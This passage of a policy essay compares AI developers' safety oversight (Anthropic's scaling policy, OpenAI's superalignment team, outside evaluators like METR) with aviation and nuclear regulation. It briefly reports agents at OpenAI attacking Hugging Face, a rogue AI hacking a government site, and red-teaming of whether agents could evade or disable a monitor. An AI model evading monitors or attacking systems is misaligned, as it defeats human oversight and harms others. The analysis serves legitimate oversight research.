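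Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged protection against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

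Ambiguity about the level of risk is the reason that bears most directly on standards, and Anthropic has good evidence for it. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

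Even so, ambiguity did not force Anthropic to give up its rule. By its own account, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it assumed the model had and added the safeguards. That worked because the safeguards were practical to add. The company expected the next ones to be much harder to add, perhaps impossible, and the old rule would then have required it to stop.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favor of arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, gives the reply that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The reply is accurate, but Anthropic's power to revise its own standard is the difference from aviation. Its chief executive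 and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is also part of Anthropic's governance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains some binding language. The company will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause.

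NASA, by contrast, kept its inconvenient rule against shedding foam and relabeled each violation, calling foam strikes "in-family", so the Columbia board could later use the files to list every departure. Anthropic changed its rule openly, before breaking it, and published its reasons, which is much more honest than NASA's relabeling. But a later investigator would have no waivers to count, because a model released under the new policy doesn't depart from any requirement. The comparable evidence is in the policy's changelog, which lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

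#### A threshold met in November

Anthropic has had to revise its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress several times. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised the definition again in April and July 2026. In July it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

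In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. But METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July 15. On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything its current models had shown.

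Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had published a report the day before the filing in which it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the report concerned one model and the filing concerned where the company's research is heading. Zinner also defends the use of forecasts, arguing that by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. The point is fair, and in this respect Anthropic's rule is more cautious than one that waits for proof.

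But Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy does include plans for this threshold, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and searching them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model that reaches the threshold. It does not require the company to stop at this point unless one of the competitor conditions applies. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer knows in advance that it will not get a certificate if its airliner misses the one-in-a-billion target. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version as the latest.

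#### Models and certification cycles

At the rate of launches Robinson oversaw, OpenAI would release about 17 models in the time Boeing needed to certify one derivative of an existing airliner. A company can easily keep a trained model unchanged by locking the file, but a thorough study can take longer than the model stays at the frontier, as Anthropic's laboratory trial did. Engineers then have to argue that a finding about the old model applies to its successor.

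Anthropic has partly separated its checking from its launches for this reason. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for certain new models. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. The company said this makes it easier to be thorough without adding recent changes at short notice. Aviation engineers also want a design to stop changing during its review, but in aviation the new design has to wait until the review is finished.

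### What OpenAI lost with the superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research. The team aimed to take four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over those four years.

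The team's best-known experiment shows how far its work was from enforcing a standard. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and nobody knew how, so in December 2023 the researchers tested an analogy. They had a model about as strong as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, label examples for the far stronger GPT-4, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than its weak supervisor. With an added technique, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, still short of what it could do with correct labels. The result was encouraging, but the experiment tested a substitute for the real problem and gave inspectors no way to pass or fail a product.

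Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members into its wider research to help the company reach its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over scientific leadership of alignment work.

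OpenAI's account could be true even if the superalignment team lost a great deal. Researchers who join other groups keep their skills and may find better uses for them, but they also get new managers with other priorities. No one skipped an inspection or waived a requirement. If a later model had gone wrong in the summer of 2024, an investigator could not have pointed to a check that the team would have made.

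Computing power is the easiest part of the loss to measure, because a company's systems record who uses it. But OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. Twenty percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 would be only 5 percent of the total if the total later quadrupled, and OpenAI did not say how fast the team would receive its share over the four years. Usage records for the ten months would show whether the allocation was on course, but neither OpenAI nor its critics published any. The public has only the claims of anonymous sources, which Leike partly supported, and OpenAI's statements, which were more about the future than the past.

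Published papers are a poor measure of how well a safety team is doing, because they can appear after the team has gone. In June and July 2024, after its team had gone, OpenAI released former members' work on finding recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, on models that help people find errors in code, and on making a model's reasoning easier to check. Headcount can also mislead, because a researcher who moves to a product group may still be included in the company's total for safety staff.

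A better measure would start with the questions the team set out to answer, such as how to tell whether a model smarter than its testers is hiding something. For each question, a board could ask who works on it now, with how much computing power, and which future decision depends on the answer. This would show whether the company had stopped looking for an answer it would need, as NASA discovered it had done with foam. It would not show whether the research would have succeeded, since the superalignment team could have received its full 20 percent and still failed.

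### Foam that no test had covered

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to work out what a large piece of foam does to a shuttle's wing at high speed. The specifications prohibited such a strike but gave the engineers no guidance on what to do after one.

The engineers used Crater, an equation that estimates how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had fitted it to impact tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and NASA normally used it for small debris such as ice. In their briefing, the engineers put the foam that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The Columbia board later settled on about 1,200 cubic inches, which is still 400 times the volume.

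The Crater equation predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the equation had overestimated damage in the past and did not allow for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true of small debris, but nobody knew whether they held for large pieces. The wing's leading edge was made of a hard carbon composite instead of tile. For that material, the engineers had a different model, fitted to ice impacts, and they reasoned from it that foam, which is softer, would probably not penetrate the edge. They gave managers a slide with a heading that test data indicated "conservatism", and put the volumes of the test debris and the foam at the bottom.

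In a test for the board in July 2003, a block of foam of about the right size was fired at a leading-edge panel and made a hole roughly 16 inches across. NASA could have done this test at any time in the previous two decades, but nobody had a pressing reason to ask for it while managers regarded foam as a repair problem.

Industrial safety offices depend on research and can be badly hurt without it. This weakens the objection that a precedent such as Columbia cannot apply to a research team. The resemblance is strongest where an AI safety team has to predict a powerful model's behavior from tests on a weaker one, or a model's behavior in use from laboratory tests. In both fields, someone should record the range that the tests covered and how far outside it the decision lies. The engineers on Columbia's damage team recorded that they were outside the test range by a factor of 640, but neither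 they nor their managers treated this as a reason to distrust the conclusion. NASA's managers also required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when they should have required proof that it was safe, and so treated a gap in knowledge as permission to proceed.

Whether a large piece of foam could break a carbon panel was still a narrow question, and one test settled it in an afternoon. Few of the superalignment team's questions were like that. Most of an AI safety team's work falls outside any existing standard, which happens only occasionally in an industrial safety office.

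### The dispute over borrowed methods

Several developers want to fill the gap with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and offshore oil, railways and defense later adopted it. It suits a field without settled standards because the developer argues that the system is safe instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements. Similarly, Anthropic's policy now calls for "a strong argument" at each threshold, where it used to specify controls.

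*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for adopting the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly defend a decision to deploy, using tests on a finished model. The paper compares this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine against bird strikes, but the test is one piece of the evidence, and they consider the engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. An AI developer who reports only that testers found nothing wrong makes a much weaker argument.

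They want developers to keep hazard logs, record which risks remain after each safeguard, and name the person who accepts them. Their example traces two hazards, a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps make weapons, through training, release and later monitoring. They also criticize the suggestion that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for weak systems. A more capable and less transparent model seems to them to need a safer organization around it, much as the Columbia board thought about shuttles.

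Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no equivalent of standards such as ISO 26262 for cars, from which other industries derive detailed requirements, and that many quantitative methods will probably be hard to apply to it. Their treatment of extinction is less convincing. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity is unlimited, then any chance of extinction is an unlimited risk. They answer with a British principle under which a company must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. But no cost is grossly more than an unlimited loss, so somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable. Aviation regulators settled on one in a billion, but nobody with comparable authority has set a figure for AI.

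A more basic doubt comes from *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI with the abilities of a highly capable person. The essay is a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. Its author is a physicist who spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

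Those colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do and under what conditions. Their models predicted the performance of the whole from the tolerances of the parts, and they designed tests whose measurements they could compare with the predictions, so that a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked. The probe's instrument worked the first time, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

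The physicist answers the title's question no in one sense and yes in another. An engineer can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a given error. Nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of yet. The physicist also answers yes because such systems will have to behave well the first time they get the chance to take power irreversibly, and the engineers' practices are the only known way to get a new system right on the first try. The physicist writes "I don't know!" about how to apply those practices.

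Readers of the essay reasonably objected that developers already write long specifications of how a chatbot should respond to requests about weapons or medicine, and that these work fairly well. One reader proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. The physicist compared this to certifying a car on a dry indoor track at walking pace, when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Another reader favored the approach of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. In her approach, engineers specify only the outcomes they refuse to accept and the conditions that could lead to them, rather than everything a system does. This seems the most promising suggestion, though the essay's author doubts that anyone can yet guarantee even that an AI will not break the law.

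The paper and the essay conflict less than their tone suggests. Feakins and colleagues quote a standard definition of a safety case, which refers to "a given application in a given operating environment". A developer can describe the application and environment of a customer-service model, and can keep a useful hazard log for it today. The essay is about systems for which nobody can describe either. The disagreement matters most for models in between, such as agents that do a developer's internal research with little supervision, because their managers know the task but not everything the agents may do to finish it.

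Borrowing safety practices from other fields can also do harm. A commenter on *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies*, another LessWrong post, expects most lessons from aviation and medicine to fail in AI research, though open reporting of problems is one exception. Checklists work in those fields because practitioners understand their work well enough to know what to list. The commenter argues that importing burdensome procedures that don't fit a company's work will probably lead to normalization of deviance. Researchers who have to complete a form that never affects a decision will soon complete it late or carelessly, and their managers will get used to that, even when the form contains something important.

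## Can anyone outside the company stop it?

Nuclear plants require a lot of paperwork, and a company that neglects it can lose its permission to operate the reactor. AI developers in the United States need no permission to train a model or, in ordinary circumstances, to release one. This difference is a weaker reason to set aside the industrial precedents than it may seem, because neither NASA nor BP's Texas City refinery needed a safety license to operate.

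### What a license does for a safety office

A license is permission from an outside authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. American nuclear reactors are the clearest case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to run one without a license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. Each license includes technical specifications, which set limits for that plant and state what operators must do, and how quickly, if a limit is exceeded.

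Suppose an engineer in a nuclear plant's safety office finds the reactor's hot, pressurized cooling water seeping through the metal that contains it. The plant's license typically allows no leakage of this kind and gives operators six hours to shut the reactor down and 36 to cool it. The plant manager may hate the timing but has little room to argue, because the license requires the shutdown. By contrast, a safety researcher at an AI developer who wants to stop a launch usually has to persuade an executive that the danger justifies the delay.

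If a manager at a nuclear plant stalls, an engineer can talk to a government inspector who works on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, generally at least two to a site. They have an office at the plant and may go anywhere in it without notice. Federal law forbids the company to punish an employee for talking to them. The NRC can fine the company, order the plant to close or revoke its license, and prosecutors can bring charges over deliberate violations.

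The rules also govern the company's organization chart. Since 1970, federal regulations have required reactor operators to give their quality assurance staff direct access to senior managers and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule". In 2003, the Columbia board recommended to NASA what reactor operators had been required to do for three decades. OpenAI did not need anyone's approval to put safety and research under one vice president in July 2026.

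Licensing is only as effective as the regulator that enforces it, and regulators can be weakened too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described funding and personnel cuts at the NRC under the Trump administration. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, White House orders in 2025 also gave the president's budget office a say over the commission's rules and directed the commission to license plants faster. The paper calls for Congress to reverse those orders.

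### Who approved the shuttle, and who approved Davis-Besse

NASA approved its own shuttle flights. Its managers held a readiness review before each launch and signed the certificate, and no outside body had to agree. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could visit, ask questions and publish criticism, but NASA did not have to follow its advice. When the panel warned that it was complacent to call the shuttle mature, NASA cut the inspections anyway.

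BP's Texas City refinery had to follow federal process safety rules but did not need a license from a safety authority. In the years before the explosion, federal inspectors had visited mostly after accidents. Of the three organizations, only Boeing needed an outside authority's approval for its product, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. NASA needed no such approval for its shuttle flights, so the Columbia comparison fits AI developers quite closely on this point.

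Congress has sometimes deliberately limited safety regulators' power. The FAA licenses commercial space launches to protect people on the ground, but a 2004 law bars it from setting passenger safety rules except in response to deaths, serious injuries or dangerous close calls. Passengers sign a statement that they know the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. Congress wanted the young industry to learn from experience before regulators set rules. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress kept extending it, and in 2024 moved the end date to January 1, 2028.

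Opponents of AI licensing can make the same argument, that rules should wait until more is known. It has some force, given how often Anthropic has had to rewrite its own thresholds. But space tourists accept the risk in writing, while most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have not agreed to it.

#### The hole in the reactor lid

A license did not prevent one of the worst near misses at an American reactor. Early in 2001, workers at a South Carolina plant found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. In August the NRC asked other plants about their nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by December 31. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, preferred to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and agreed with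 the company that the inspection could wait until February 16.

A few weeks after the shutdown, a nozzle shifted while workers were repairing it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through some six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the coolant. If the lining had burst with the reactor running, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

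The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while this was happening. Rust and boric acid had been clogging filters in the containment building for years, and plant staff had photographed rusty deposits on the lid in 2000. Yet Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the agency's inspections had given it an incomplete picture of the plant. The NRC's inspector general was harsher, concluding that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it had informally come to expect absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC had every power it needed, but it required proof that the plant was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe, as NASA's managers did with Columbia's engineers a little over a year later.

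The license mattered more afterwards. The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed until March 2004 and proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. FirstEnergy had misled the agency about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. An AI developer that postponed one of its own tests by seven weeks would not have needed to negotiate with anyone, and outsiders might never have learned of the delay.

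### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Reactor operators also inspect each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident had damaged every company with a reactor, including those that had done nothing wrong, and executives saw that another might end the industry.

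Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team spends a couple of weeks watching people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare, in front of peers whose opinion probably matters to them. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade makes a plant's insurance more expensive.

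In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI. Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another because a reckless release by one tempts the others to follow. Bhardwaj accepts that government regulation remains essential, but sees a more immediate question in whether the companies can act on their own before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. The piece's warnings include a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

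The case has merits. INPO's reviewers know the work, whereas government inspectors are often criticized for not knowing it, and companies could set up an equivalent without waiting for Congress. Peer review also handles unsettled standards better than law does, because experienced people can identify a poor practice before anyone has written a rule against it. The hostage argument seems right about reputation, since after the Hugging Face attack few members of the public probably distinguished carefully between OpenAI's agents and anyone else's.

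INPO's most famous success makes the proposal look less promising. For years during the 1980s, INPO repeatedly told Philadelphia Electric's managers that their Peach Bottom plant was badly run, but they did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. With the reactors idle and the company losing money, INPO's president took its criticism to the company's board, and in 1988 the company's president and chairman both left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC.

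AI developers also compete more directly than the founders of INPO did. In 1979, American electric utilities mostly had regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and the information most useful to a peer reviewer is often what the company most wants to hide from a rival. They would probably have to use reviewers from outside the industry, and so lose part of INPO's advantage.

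Getting companies to join is another difficulty. Futurism, citing E&E News, reported that several new reactor companies have been avoiding requests to join INPO. If companies in a licensed industry hesitate to join a respected organization that is more than forty years old, an AI developer that thinks it is ahead may well refuse to join an AI equivalent.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a similar body to set standards and test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police each other. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the authority and approves its rules. Without a law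 and a regulator behind it, an AI version of INPO could still usefully spread good practice and embarrass a careless chief executive, but it could do little about one who didn't mind the bad publicity.

### What the law required in December 2026

An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have some legal backing, but less than INPO has. The measures below differ in whether they license models, inspect them or require companies to disclose information.

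| Measure | Status | License before release | Inspection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No routine inspection | Yes |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | First duties begin January 2027 | No | Audits by third parties | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | No, but regulators can order a withdrawal | Yes, when regulators choose | Yes, partly in confidence |
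| China, generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | In effect, for services to the public | Security assessment before registration | Yes, to the regulator |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Rules it out | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Companies pledge to use outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Pending in the House | Review required before release | By the National Security Agency | To that agency |
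| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | No | Embedded outside evaluators | To the evaluators |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Power to block some releases | In dispute | Unknown |

California's law comes closest to giving an AI safety team a legal duty it can cite. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

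A safety researcher in California can therefore tell an executive that ignoring the company's framework would be illegal. The executive can then amend the framework, because the law requires only that the company publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with these duties. OpenAI was spending $1 million every two days on searching its agents' records.

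New York came closer to a prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law followed California in requiring disclosure and created a state office to oversee it. Illinois went further than both in requiring audits. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) also reports that California's governor ordered officials in September to explore an AI "kill switch", which would be a kind of gate if built.

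The European Union has the strongest powers over models already on sale. Developers of the most capable general models must notify the European Commission of them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company selling in Europe, the Commission could become the kind of backup regulator that INPO relied on, although it has barely begun to use these powers.

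China comes closest to requiring a license. Before a company offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard sets pass marks, such as refusing at least 95 percent of a set of questions the model should not answer. But the tests mostly concern illegal and politically forbidden content, and a model can easily pass them and still be dangerous in ways that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are meant to catch.

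The European and Chinese rules also apply mainly to products that companies offer to others. A reactor operator needs approval before loading fuel. No comparable approval is required for starting a large training run or using a new model internally, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

#### Eighteen days in June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. According to Mills, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or to let foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, use them. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their full hacking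 capabilities.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. The department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30.

Someone outside an AI company can stop a model, and the department has done so. It acted and then reversed itself quickly, which nuclear regulators rarely manage. But it used a law meant for keeping technology away from foreigners. Anthropic's safety team had no published standard to meet beforehand and no inspector to consult, and the next company cannot easily tell what would prompt a similar letter. A license helps a safety office mainly because everyone knows the terms in advance. An emergency order usefully gives executives a reason to fear the government, but it does much less to help a researcher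 in a routine dispute over a test result.

Congress may create a more regular outside check. Mills describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require developers to let in outside evaluators.

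The Senate draft is potentially the most important. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, describes a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and a government power to block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge that power in court. The draft's sponsors still disagreed in September about who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the negotiators dropped the blocking power and kept the override, safety teams could have less law to cite than they do now.

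### What invited reviewers could do

Outsiders gained extensive access to two developers in 2026 because the companies invited them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. One of its researchers also spent three weeks at OpenAI that summer with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at Anthropic at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included the computing power used for different kinds of training, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts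 for a future one. The team is about as large as the pair of resident inspectors at a typical reactor, but the NRC can also send specialists when the inspectors find something odd.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Because Anthropic's own threshold depends on a doubling, a figure of 2 would reach it but 1.4 would not.

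METR had already shown in May that it would contradict Anthropic, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, and found that the company had concluded too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

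The August report raised a more serious problem, because an outsider with only the public version could not have known how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was. METR reviewed the report in November alongside its main assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version, which put the acceleration below twofold, with the private one that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the total might plausibly exceed two. From the figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold, though it did not give METR's findings as its reason.

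#### Redactions and a canceled check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the missing material affected the findings. For the November assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

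Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing the methods behind the acceleration could make matters worse. Nuclear inspectors also keep some information secret, but another arm of government can usually see it. Here the public has to trust METR's account, and METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

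METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify a very similar split there when the superalignment team complained about its promised 20 percent. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the check, but an NRC licensee cannot cancel an inspection halfway through. METR could only tell the public that Anthropic had done so.

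At OpenAI, the reviewers tested the system that watches the company's internal AI agents for misbehavior. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says they had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen of its staff. They examined how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could evade it or switch it off. They found several previously unknown weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Most of the report remains private, which is sensible because it is effectively a guide to avoiding the monitor.

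METR and Redwood Research's findings apply to OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21, when the company was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR has not checked those repairs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), whereas a resident inspector would go back and check them.

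#### Access without authority

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. During the autumn assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

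Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which are fairly good evidence against the charge that friendship would keep METR quiet, but the point about authority still holds. A bank that shuts out its supervisors breaks the law, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR recognizes that companies could deny it access in future because it is willing to criticize redactions, and no law would require them to let it back in.

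Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) tries to answer part of this objection. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in it, and it has begun giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, so it depends less on one group's goodwill. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw quietly, but it still decides which evaluators to admit and what they may publish.

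Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and she named aviation among the fields where such assessments had fallen short. She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and an obligation to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act might require companies to invite outside evaluators, but an evaluator with no power over the release would still be closer to NASA's advisory panel than to the NRC.

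Unlike METR, Congress can already subpoena Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it do so, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawmakers should read the full assessment. They would not need a new statute to ask for the redacted pages.

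## What would a failure look like, and who would see it?

When a plane crashes, everyone can see that something went wrong. When the second 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, investigators knew the minute it happened and the field where it hit. In the wreckage they found a screw from the tail mechanism in the position that pushes the nose down. The screw and satellite tracking that resembled the Lion Air flight's led the FAA to ground the aircraft three days after the crash, later than most other regulators.

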